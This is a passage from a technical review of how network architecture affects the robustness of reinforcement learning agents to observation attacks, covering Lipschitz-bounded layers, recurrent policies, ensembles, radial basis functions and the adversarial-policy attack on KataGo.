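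Korkmaz compared training methods, not network sizes, so it isn't clear whether a larger policy would ease or worsen this problem. Extra capacity could let an agent resist small perturbations without becoming more sensitive to brightness, or it could let the agent fit the training attack more closely. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to train policies of several widths against one attack, then test them on new attacks and natural changes.

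## Policies built with a limit on sensitivity

Adversarial training makes a policy less sensitive only where the training attack tests it. A programmer can instead build the network so that its Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value γ (not the discount factor), whatever its weights, depth or width. The programmer can then choose the network's size and its sensitivity limit separately. If large policies did badly under attack only because they were more sensitive, a fixed limit should remove their disadvantage.

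### Choosing the limit in advance

A sequence of layers can't increase the distance between two inputs if none of its layers does. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, multiplied the observation by √γ, passed it through layers of this kind and multiplied the result by √γ again. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most √γ × 1 × … × 1 × √γ = γ. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units has the same limit as one with six hidden layers of 256, although the product-of-norms bounds for ordinary networks of these sizes differ more than a hundredfold at initialisation. Pedley and colleagues showed that pruning can also lower a bound on sensitivity, but it doesn't let the programmer choose the value.

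A low limit on sensitivity does little by itself to protect an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. Dividing every score by ten also divides the Lipschitz constant by ten, but it doesn't change any action. The agent is safe when the best score leads by a wide margin relative to the limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on classifiers, gives the exact rule: if the best score leads by M, no input change of Euclidean size below M/(√2 × γ) can alter the choice. A lead of 2 with a γ of 10 protects against changes of up to 0.14. Training with PPO creates an incentive to widen the lead, because PPO draws actions at random with probabilities that depend on the scores, and an agent with nearly equal scores plays almost at random.

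### Four kinds of layer

Barbara and colleagues compared four ways to build a layer that can't increase distances. The simplest is spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. This guarantees the limit but can leave the network far below it. A large square matrix of random weights stretches a typical input about half as much as the input it stretches most, so after normalisation a typical input keeps about half its length at each layer. Three layers leave about an eighth of the length, and seven leave less than a hundredth. Training can even out the stretching, but a deep network starts with much more to correct than a shallow one.

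An almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides each column of the matrix by a number that depends on how much that column overlaps with the others. During training, the columns tend to become nearly perpendicular, which brings the stretching factors closer to 1.

A Cayley layer makes all the singular values of its weight matrix exactly 1. It takes any square matrix P, computes A = P − Pᵀ and uses the weights W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The resulting matrix is orthogonal, so it rotates its input without changing the length. The linear part of the network therefore preserves length, however many of these layers it has.

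The activation functions still make some of the permitted sensitivity unusable. Suppose a policy with one input x should output |x|, pushing harder the further x is from zero. Two ReLU units can compute this as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input weights are 1 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and 1, so each layer has a norm of √2. The product of the norms is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If every layer must have a norm of at most 1, both layers have to shrink by a factor of √2, and the network can output only |x|/2, which uses half of the permitted sensitivity. Adding more hidden units doesn't help.

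A Sandwich layer avoids this by taking the activation function into account:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Here σ is the activation function, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and the rows of the matrix [A B] are perpendicular and have length 1. The guarantee relies on the slope of a ReLU never being negative. In the example, the slope of the network is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two units. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. A Sandwich network with a γ of 1 can therefore output |x| exactly, even though the norms of its weight matrices multiply to 2. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, introduced the layer and proved that it can represent every network that satisfies the tightest bound known to be computable in reasonable time.

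They also tested how much of the limit each design uses by fitting networks to a square wave, whose sudden jumps require the steepest slope available. With a γ of 10, the Sandwich network reached 94% of the permitted slope, the orthogonal one 64.5% and the almost-orthogonal one 47.9%. With a γ of 1, the product of the norms of the Sandwich network's weight matrices was 65.9, which would have overstated the network's sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

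Later comparisons outside reinforcement learning also mostly favour Sandwich layers. In *LDLT ℒ-Lipschitz Network* (2025), classifiers with Sandwich layers had an average accuracy rank of 2.0, where 1 is best, and those with orthogonal layers had 3.4. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) used Lipschitz networks to certify that a controller is stable. For a pendulum, the certified region covered 74% of the state space with Sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. For a pole on a cart, it covered about 5% with all three.

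The design can restrict which image sizes and layers a policy uses. *LipKernel* (2024) points out that the original Sandwich layers for images accepted only image sizes that are powers of two. The usual 84 × 84 game frames don't meet this requirement. According to Brau and colleagues, standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so a policy that uses them would have to replace them to get a limit this way.

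### Swinging up a pendulum

Barbara and colleagues first trained PPO agents to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The ordinary policies had four layers of 32 units and the Sandwich policies had four layers of 21, so both had about the same number of parameters. The researchers trained ten policies for each setting.

Without an attack, the limit reduced the return only slightly, from −153 for the ordinary policy to −157 for the Sandwich policy with a γ of 4. (The best possible return is slightly below zero because the pendulum starts away from the target.) The researchers then tested both policies with observations delayed by two time steps, or 0.1 seconds, and separately with adversarial perturbations to the observations with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.11. In both tests, only the Sandwich policy kept the pendulum upright, with small oscillations under attack.

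This attack was stronger than most gradient attacks on agents. Because the simulator was differentiable, the researchers could adjust a whole sequence of perturbations to lower the return, instead of only changing the next action. A simple calculation suggests why the limit helped. If the policy's output is the torque, an attack of size 0.11 can change it by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton metres, while going from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other takes a change of 2.

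Robustness to delays and attacks fell gradually as the limit, γ, rose. The exception was the tightest limit tested, γ = 3, which harmed performance even without a disturbance.

### Noise and attacks in Pong

The second experiment compared all four layer types on Pong, where the best score is 21 and the worst is −21. Barbara and colleagues trained four policies per setting and tested each in 20 games. They added uniform random noise, then used projected gradient descent to change the network's output as much as possible at every step, with a limit on either the total Euclidean change to the image or the change in each pixel. The last three columns give the smallest disturbance that made the agent lose on average, so higher is better. These sizes appear to be on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. "Measured sensitivity" is the highest sensitivity a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant may be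 higher.

| Layer type | γ | Clean score | Measured sensitivity | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 738 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | 6.05 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 1.21 | 24.7 | 15.0 | 9.80 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 42.4 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Almost-orthogonal | 20 | −9.28 | 7.62 | – | – | – |
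| Almost-orthogonal | 100 | 8.85 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 5 | 13.6 | 4.56 | 23.7 | 106 | 1.52 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 8.99 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 20 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 23.1 | 129 | 1.36 |
| Cayley | 100 | 20.4 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 4.16 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 6.90 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 12.4 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
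| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich policy with a γ of 10 was the most robust in all three tests. It withstood nearly twice as much random noise as the ordinary network, Euclidean attacks over ten times as large and per-pixel attacks more than five times as large, and its clean score was only 0.6 points lower. Sandwich layers beat Cayley layers throughout when γ was below 20, but Cayley layers withstood larger Euclidean attacks when γ was 20 or higher.

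Low sensitivity didn't guarantee robustness. The normalised policy with a γ of 60 had about a thirtieth of the ordinary network's measured sensitivity, yet in every test it took a smaller disturbance to make it lose than to make the ordinary network lose, because it was barely winning without any disturbance.

Like the action-difference attack, the attacks used on Pong are designed only to cause a large change in the output, so an attacker trained by reinforcement learning might succeed with smaller perturbations.

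### When the limit is too tight

At a γ of 20 or below, neither spectral normalisation nor almost-orthogonal layers produced a winning Pong policy. The Sandwich policy with a γ of 5 scored 17.5 with a measured sensitivity of 4.16, while the spectrally normalised policy with a γ of 20 scored −18.7 with a higher measured sensitivity of 6.05. Evidently, a smooth policy can play Pong well, but the first two designs either can't represent one or train too poorly to find it.

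Both Cayley and Sandwich policies scored slightly lower at the tightest limit, a γ of 5, than at 20, which is harder to explain. Barbara and colleagues note that the Sandwich policies may not have finished training, since policies with tighter limits learned more slowly. Training in both tasks also used settings chosen for ordinary networks. Longer runs with separate tuning would show whether the limit or the training held these agents back.

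They give a more specific reason for the pendulum. Its best policy is known to switch sharply between pushing one way and pushing the other, so a network with a γ of 3 may be unable to represent any good policy. Here the network underfits because its sensitivity is limited, not because it has too few weights.

*Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) shows a different way that training can fail under a limit that a better design can meet. Its networks predict how a legged robot will move and are used for planning, not as policies. Under tight limits, an ordinary Lipschitz network collapsed during training, while a smoother design with the same kind of guarantee converged. The collapse coincided with some layers' Lipschitz constants shrinking much more than others'.

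### A limit for attacks on every pixel

The limit in the Pong experiment applies to Euclidean distance, so it gives only a weak guarantee against attacks that change every pixel slightly. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds SortRL, a policy whose scores can't change by more than the largest change in any single input.

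Each unit adds learned biases to its inputs, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1, so they add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does any sorted value or the weighted sum. Adding layers or units doesn't change this limit.

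An attack of size ε can lower the best action's score by up to ε and raise the second-best's by up to ε, so the action can't change if the best score leads by more than 2ε. This guarantee is much more useful than the loose SA-MDP bound on lost value. If the lead exceeds 2ε at every step of an episode, the attack can't reduce the return.

The network is hard to train directly by reinforcement learning because its layers must subtract their average output, which drifts as the agent's observations change. Nie and colleagues instead trained an ordinary agent first, recorded 100,000 of its states and actions in each video game, and trained the new network to copy those actions. The training loss emphasised copying at first, then gradually put more weight on widening the chosen action's lead over the other actions.

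These are the mean scores on four Atari games, with attacks by ten steps of projected gradient descent:

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, ε = 5/255 | Best earlier method, ε = 5/255 | SortRL, clean | SortRL, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 31,545 | 43,697 | 40,905 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.9 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,183 | 1,324 | 1,318 |

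Nie and colleagues also attacked agents on two Procgen-style games, CoinRun and Jumper. This is one of the few tests that attack agents on separate evaluation levels. On CoinRun's evaluation levels, an attack with an ε of 5/255 cut the PPO agent's score from 6.65 to 3.36, while the SortRL agent's score fell from 7.33 to 7.20. In Jumper, the PPO agent fell from 4.22 to 3.15, and the SortRL agent stayed at 4.65. On simpler control tasks, including LunarLander, SortRL lost a little clean return.

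At an ε of 1/255, the guarantee covered at least 99.69% of actions in each Atari game, which leaves about three unprotected actions in a 1,000-step episode of BankHeist. The scores at 5/255 depend on the attacks tested. Nie and colleagues also tried stronger gradient attacks and larger perturbations, and SortRL still scored 27.2 in Freeway at 20/255, compared with 21.2 for the best earlier method. They did not report results against a trained attacker.

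The comparison with DQN changes both the architecture and the training method. Copying a teacher is unlikely to explain the gain by itself, since Schott and colleagues report that networks trained by distillation, a related form of copying, remain vulnerable to strong attacks. The loss that widens the lead could still account for much of the gain.

### Limits that stabilise training

Researchers had already used spectral normalisation in reinforcement learning, but to stabilise training. In algorithms such as soft actor-critic, the actor learns by following the gradient of the critic's value estimate with respect to the action. If that estimate changes very steeply with the action, the actor's updates become huge. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, found that this happened when they replaced small networks with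 deep ones that had residual connections and layer normalisation.

Overfitting didn't explain the failure. In a task where the deep network did badly, its critic's error on the agent's own stored data rose far above that of the small network, whereas an overfitted critic should have had a lower error. Spectral normalisation on every layer except the first and last fixed most of the problem. These are average returns for DDPG, another actor-critic algorithm, over ten runs:

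| Task | Small network | Deep network | Deep, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Hopper, standing | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher, easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

Bjorck and colleagues normalised both the actor and the critic, but their explanation concerns the critic. Neither network ended up with a useful limit on its sensitivity. The first and last layers could still have any norm. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so two blocks can quadruple a difference between inputs even if the inner layers never increase differences. Layer normalisation can also magnify small differences enormously when its inputs are nearly equal. The higher returns are therefore not evidence that the deeper actors would withstand an attack on their observations.

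Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied value-based agents, in which the same network predicts values and chooses actions. Normalising only the second-to-last layer raised a DQN's mean score on 54 Atari games from 358% to 720% of the human level. To test whether smoothness explained the improvement, they trained 2,400 agents with twelve network sizes on simplified Atari games and measured the steepest gradient each agent met in 100,000 steps of play. Among three-layer networks, the ordinary agents had steeper gradients than the normalised ones. This was not true of deeper networks, where normalised agents often scored higher without being smoother.

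They then left the network unrestricted and only shrank its gradients by the same factor normalisation would have used. This recovered the improvement in score, so normalisation had helped mainly by changing the size of the training steps.

The same experiments also varied network depth and width. Ordinary shallow agents improved as they got wider, while deeper ones stopped benefiting from extra size. Normalising one or a few layers helped at every size, but normalising more than half the layers of a five-layer network harmed learning. This fits the failure of fully normalised policies in Pong three years later.

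Robot researchers have since applied limits to the actor itself. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) normalises every layer of a walking robot's actor. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), the main aim of such work has been to stop the robot from shaking, and most of it has limited sensitivity equally in every direction. Walking without shaking shows that a robot can tolerate ordinary sensor noise, which is much easier to withstand than disturbances chosen by an attacker.

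### Tasks that need sharp switches

A limit on sensitivity forces the policy to change gradually between situations that require different actions. A controller that must go from a torque of −1 to 1 needs a distance of at least 2/γ to do so, which is 0.5 for a γ of 4 and 0.67 for a γ of 3. Within that band, the controller pushes more weakly than it should.

The same applies to an agent that chooses between two actions. For the agent to take one action with 99% probability, that action's score must exceed the other's by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Switching to 99% for the other action therefore changes the difference between the scores by 9.2. Since that difference can change by at most √2 × γ per unit of distance, the switch needs a distance of at least 6.5/γ, which is 0.65 for γ = 10 and 1.3 for γ = 5.

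Two images can be far enough apart for a policy with limited sensitivity to switch completely between them. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1 and a two-pixel ball moves to a new place. Four pixels change, and if each changes by 0.6, the two frames are 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 apart. A policy with a γ of 10 can switch completely over that distance, but one with a γ of 5 can't quite do so. An agent that reads the ball's position as a single number might have to switch over a distance of 0.01, which would take a γ of 650.

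Gogianu and colleagues point out that the true value function can change abruptly between similar states. In Pong, for example, an action may hardly matter at one moment and lose the point at the next. This is an argument against tight limits on the sensitivity of critics and DQNs. It applies less directly to an actor, which may need the same action in both states even though their values differ.

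*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that no single limit on sensitivity suits every region of the input range, so a global limit can rule out the best policy. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), which trains policies to copy demonstrations, derives a guarantee for the SA-MDP from the policy's local sensitivity around each state. It still trains with a global limit and reports the usual trade-off between performance and robustness. A local limit could let a policy change its actions sharply where the task requires it, but an attacker could then target those regions.

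### Changing the size under a fixed limit

The clearest evidence on size comes from Wang and Manchester's image classifiers. They trained three sizes of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all with a γ of 2. This table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with attacks limited by Euclidean distance:

| Layer type | Parameters | Clean | Attack of 36/255 | Attack of 108/255 |
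|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 3 million | 48.7 | 38.6 | 24.0 |
| Orthogonal | 12 million | 51.1 | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| Orthogonal | 48 million | 52.2 | 42.5 | 27.4 |
| Sandwich | 3 million | 54.2 | 44.3 | 28.4 |
| Sandwich | 12 million | 56.5 | 47.1 | 31.5 |
| Sandwich | 48 million | 57.5 | 48.5 | 32.9 |

Accuracy rose with size under every attack, and the gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrank slightly for the Sandwich networks. This fits the universal law of robustness, under which a smooth fit to the data can require many parameters. But layer type mattered more than size. The smallest Sandwich network scored higher in every column than the largest orthogonal one, which had 16 times as many parameters. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, nearly quadrupling the Sandwich network's size added less than one percentage point of accuracy, both on clean images and under attack.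 The comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

No published study of attacks on reinforcement learning agents seems to vary depth or width while holding the limit γ fixed. Barbara and colleagues kept the parameter count roughly constant in the pendulum task, and Nie and colleagues compared training methods and attack strengths. A test of depth would need Cayley or Sandwich layers, because with spectral normalisation a deeper policy's actual sensitivity is likely to fall further below the same nominal limit. The deeper policy could then look smoother or less capable than a shallow one because of how the limit is imposed.

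## Memory, ensembles and shallow function approximators

Limiting a policy's sensitivity makes it respond less to a false observation, but each action still depends on a single observation that may be false. Some architectural changes alter what the network computes. A network with memory can compare an observation with earlier ones, an ensemble combines several outputs, and a shallow approximator replaces the stack of layers with a weighted sum of fixed functions. These changes usually alter the number of weights too, so their effects are hard to separate from the effects of size.

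### Why past observations help

Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells, and an attacker can shift its position reading by up to one cell. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. If the previous reading was 3, the robot was in cell 2, 3 or 4, so after one step to the right it must be in cell 3, 4 or 5. Together, the two readings rule out cell 6. A feed-forward network can't rule it out because it receives only the current observation.

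Memory doesn't help against every attack. If the attacker adds one to every reading, the readings are still consistent with one another. An agent trained against this attacker could learn to subtract one, but it would then be wrong whenever the attacker was absent.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that once the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations give only indirect evidence about the state. The best policy for a POMDP usually depends on the history of observations and actions. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) lists several other works that treat observation attacks as a problem of partial observability.

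The 2021 paper tested the idea on its small grid world, where an attacker had led an otherwise optimal policy into a trap. A POMDP solver found a policy with eight internal memory states that almost eliminated the attacker's effect. Neither policy used a neural network, so the improvement can't have come from better function approximation. But the solver worked against one fixed attacker, and a new attacker trained against the eight-state policy might do more damage.

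McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can plan an optimal attack in polynomial time, whereas computing the optimal defence is NP-hard in general. In many cases, a defender can efficiently compute the best policy that ignores history. A policy that uses memory can therefore defend better, but it may be hard to find.

### Feed-forward and recurrent agents under the same attacks

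A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. The most common kind in this research is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to store, erase and pass on to the next layer. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO agents that had two hidden layers of 64 units with agents that had one ordinary layer and one LSTM layer, also of 64 units each.

They trained some agents normally and others by alternating training, in which the agent and a learned attacker take turns to improve. The table gives each agent's clean return and its lowest return under six attacks, including random noise, Robust Sarsa and a trained attacker.

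| Task and ε | Training | Feed-forward, clean | Feed-forward, worst | Recurrent, clean | Recurrent, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,167 | 636 | 3,060 | 784 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Alternating | 2,559 | 976 | 3,487 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,472 | 1,086 | 2,785 | 1,259 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Alternating | 3,138 | 2,213 | 3,920 | 3,219 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 5,696 | −513 |
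| Ant, 0.15 | Alternating | 4,894 | 33 | 5,612 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,609 | −886 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Alternating | 5,417 | 2,170 | 5,766 | 2,485 |

Memory made little difference after ordinary training, and in HalfCheetah the recurrent agent did slightly worse under attack. This makes sense, because ordinary training includes no false observations and so doesn't reward checking for them. After alternating training, the recurrent agent had higher clean and worst returns than the one without memory in all four tasks. The difference in worst return in HalfCheetah is too small to mean much, since both agents' returns varied by well over 1,000 between episodes.

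Testing with only weaker attacks would have overstated how much memory improves robustness. In HalfCheetah, the ordinary recurrent agent had a return of 4,768 under the action-difference attack and 2,899 under Robust Sarsa, compared with 1,836 and 489 for the feed-forward agent. The trained attacker brought both agents' returns below zero. One possible reason is that the weaker attacks compute each perturbation separately, while a trained attacker can mislead the agent's memory over many steps. When the agent was recurrent, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM for the attacker too.

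The recurrent agents were also larger. An LSTM layer has four sets of weights, each applied to both the new input and the previous output. For Hopper, the feed-forward actor has about 5,000 weights and the recurrent one about 33,700. The comparison didn't include a feed-forward network of the recurrent actor's size, which would have needed two layers of about 177 units. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra capacity, although the grid world shows that memory can help without it.

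The most robust agents combined memory, alternating training and the 2020 penalty on changes of action. Their worst returns were 1,772 in Hopper, 3,239 in Walker2d, 3,765 in Ant and 4,806 in HalfCheetah. The researchers report no feed-forward agent with both alternating training and the penalty, so how much memory contributed to these returns is unknown. In Ant, the penalty mattered far more than memory did. Adding memory to alternating training raised the worst return from 33 to 716, and then adding the penalty raised it to 3,765.

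### When memory is mistaken for better training

A robust training method can look better than it is because its agents have memory. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a baseline. Their paper, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, presents a way to train robust soft actor-critic agents without a separately trained attacker and compares it with several PPO methods. They used LSTM policies for the PPO methods wherever the published code offered them.

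One baseline was PPO with the 2020 penalty. It appeared more robust than earlier papers had reported, which the researchers think is "likely due to the inclusion of LSTM". These are its returns under an attacker trained with PPO, next to those of the feed-forward version in the 2021 paper:

| Task | Feed-forward, 2021 | Recurrent, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 1,528 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 4,101 |
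| Ant | 2,511 | 3,196 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,839 |

The recurrent version did better in three of the four tasks, but besides adding memory, Nakanishi and colleagues retuned the penalty and trained for 5 million steps in every task except Ant, compared with 2 million in 2021. Their explanation is plausible but untested.

The same uncertainty affects their comparisons between methods. WocaR-PPO, which trains an extra critic to estimate the worst-case value, ran without an LSTM. In Ant, its lowest return under eight attacks was −637, while the recurrent agent with the penalty never fell below 3,196. The two policies differed in architecture as well as training method, so this gap may not be due to the penalty alone. Running both methods with and without memory would show how much the training method and memory each contributed.

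In Walker2d, the ranking reversed. The recurrent agent kept a return of about 4,000 against attackers trained with PPO but fell below 300 against attackers trained with soft actor-critic, while WocaR-PPO's lowest return was 3,791. An agent with memory can thus seem almost unharmed by one trained attacker and fail against another trained with a different algorithm.

A robust agent doesn't always need memory. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, feed-forward soft actor-critic agents with two layers of 256 units had the highest worst-case return in Hopper (3,212), Walker2d (5,180) and HalfCheetah (4,647). A recurrent agent came first only in Ant. The soft actor-critic agents differ from the PPO agents in training algorithm and width as well as memory, so the results show that other changes can matter more than memory, not that memory was useless.

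### What an ensemble changes for the attacker

An ensemble of policies can choose actions by majority vote or by averaging the members' outputs. With five voters, an attacker who wants a particular action needs three votes for it. If a perturbation has an independent 30% chance of changing each vote to that action, it produces a majority only 16% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it produces a majority 68% of the time. Voting therefore helps only against perturbations that would fail against a single policy more than half the time.

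The votes are unlikely to be independent, because perturbations often transfer between policies trained on the same game, as Huang and colleagues found in 2017. If all five policies shared exactly the same weaknesses, a perturbation with a 30% chance of fooling one would have a 30% chance of fooling the ensemble.

Averaging policies also gives limited protection. If three policies have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the gradient of their average is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 times as long, so a small Euclidean attack has about 58% of the effect it would have on a single policy. If the gradients all point the same way, averaging gives no protection. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can follow the gradient of the combined output, and a trained attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one agent.

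An ensemble is also a kind of wide network. Three policies with two layers of 64 units are equivalent to one policy with two layers of 192 units in which two thirds of the connections between the hidden layers are missing. A dense policy with as many connections between its hidden layers as the ensemble has would need about 111 units per layer. To show that the division into separate policies helps, an experiment has to compare the ensemble with a dense network of about that size.

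### One driving policy with three filters

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested a different kind of ensemble, which combines three observation filters and leaves a single DQN policy unchanged. One filter adds small random noise. Another is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal observations. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main directions in which normal observations vary. The policy receives the average of the three filtered observations.

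The agent drove in two simulated tasks, a busy highway and a merge into traffic, while the fast gradient sign method perturbed every observation. These are the average results over 100 episodes:

| Condition | Highway, return | Highway, collision rate | Merge, return | Merge, collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
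| Attack, random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Attack, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| Attack, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three averaged | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The average did much better than any single filter. This is surprising, because the noise filter passes on the whole perturbation, adding a third of it to the average. A DQN changes its action only if the perturbation reverses the order of the action values, so a moderate reduction could prevent most mistakes. The filters' errors may also partly cancel. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter makes up for the others' failures, but they didn't test the filters in pairs, which would help to show whether all three matter.

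They didn't compare the ensemble with one larger filter or policy either. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the gain, though. The autoencoder has about 22,800 weights and the other two filters add very few, but on its own the autoencoder raised the highway return only from 5.87 to 6.94.

A more serious problem is that Mohan and colleagues designed the attack without accounting for the defence, computing each perturbation from the gradient of the unfiltered policy. An attacker who knew about the filters could calculate gradients through the autoencoder and the PCA filter and average over the random noise. The researchers plan to test iterated attacks and attacks that transfer from other models. So far, the results show only that the filters disrupt an attack designed for the unfiltered policy.

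The strength of the attack is also unclear, because the paper gives no value for ε. In *RoAd-RL*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, gradient attacks with an ε of up to 0.05 had almost no effect on agents in a simulated highway environment. The attack here cut the highway return by 81%, so the perturbations may have been much larger.

### Radial basis functions against deep networks

Depth might seem to be what makes agents easy to fool, since early demonstrations of these attacks used deep networks. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, compared deep agents with agents that used radial basis functions. Each such function responds most strongly at one point in the state space, its centre c, and fades smoothly with distance. The usual form is

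φ(s) = exp(−‖s − c‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how far the response spreads. The agent estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of these responses. It learns only the weights, while the centres stay fixed.

The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The deep agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of values. In both tasks, attacks lowered the deep agents' returns more than those of the radial-basis agents. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks are "jerky" because they join flat pieces at sharp angles, whereas radial basis functions interpolate smoothly.

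Their settings make this explanation plausible for the cart-pole agent. With states scaled to between 0 and 1, σ² was 2/9, so each function spread over about half of an input's range and had a maximum slope of about 1.3. But large weights could still make the sum of these functions steep, and a ReLU network can be nearly flat despite its corners. Smooth activation functions also gave no consistent advantage in Corsi and colleagues' verification tests. Measuring the slopes of the trained agents would have tested the explanation directly.

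The comparison doesn't isolate depth. The deep cart-pole network had three layers of 16 units, or 608 weights, and the mountain-car network had two layers of 100, or 10,500 weights. If the centres formed a full grid, the radial-basis agents had 162 and 48 weights. They also typically trained without a replay buffer or the separate target network that stabilises a DQN, and for different numbers of steps from the deep agents. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units would have been a better test of depth.

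The use of attacks designed for deep networks can explain only part of the gap in robustness. The simplest attack in the study used no gradients. It tried random perturbations and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest estimated value. It harmed the deep agents, while the radial-basis agents were relatively resilient, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how useful the gradients were. But the attack relied on the victim's value estimates, and poor estimates would have made it weaker. The researchers didn't use an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which would have avoided this dependence. They also scaled each agent's returns so that its return without an attack was 1, which can make a mediocre agent look robust.

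Shallow agents can, in principle, be vulnerable too. *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) points out that an adversarial example is a perturbation that minimises some measure of performance, and that definition doesn't require a deep network. Even the exact table of actions in Zhang and colleagues' grid world failed under attack.

The simplicity of the tasks also limits how far the comparison applies to larger agents. The cart-pole task has four inputs and the mountain car has two, so a coarse grid of centres covers the whole state space. With three centres per input, a full grid needs 81 functions for the cart-pole, 177,147 for Hopper's 11 inputs and about 129 million for HalfCheetah's 17. Pattanaik and colleagues trained only deep agents for the simulated robots.

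## Attacks on trained Go programs

Most of the robot policies that researchers have attacked have fewer than 100,000 weights. Policies that small might fail because they haven't learned their tasks well enough. The board game Go allows tests of much larger and more skilled agents. The mid-2022 version of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had about 46.6 million parameters and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, an opponent limited to legal moves. It won 97% of its games against this version of KataGo.

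### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups the opponent can still capture.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the attacker captures all of it, which decides the game. An amateur would avoid this by first capturing the small group inside the ring, which is easy because that group has few liberties.

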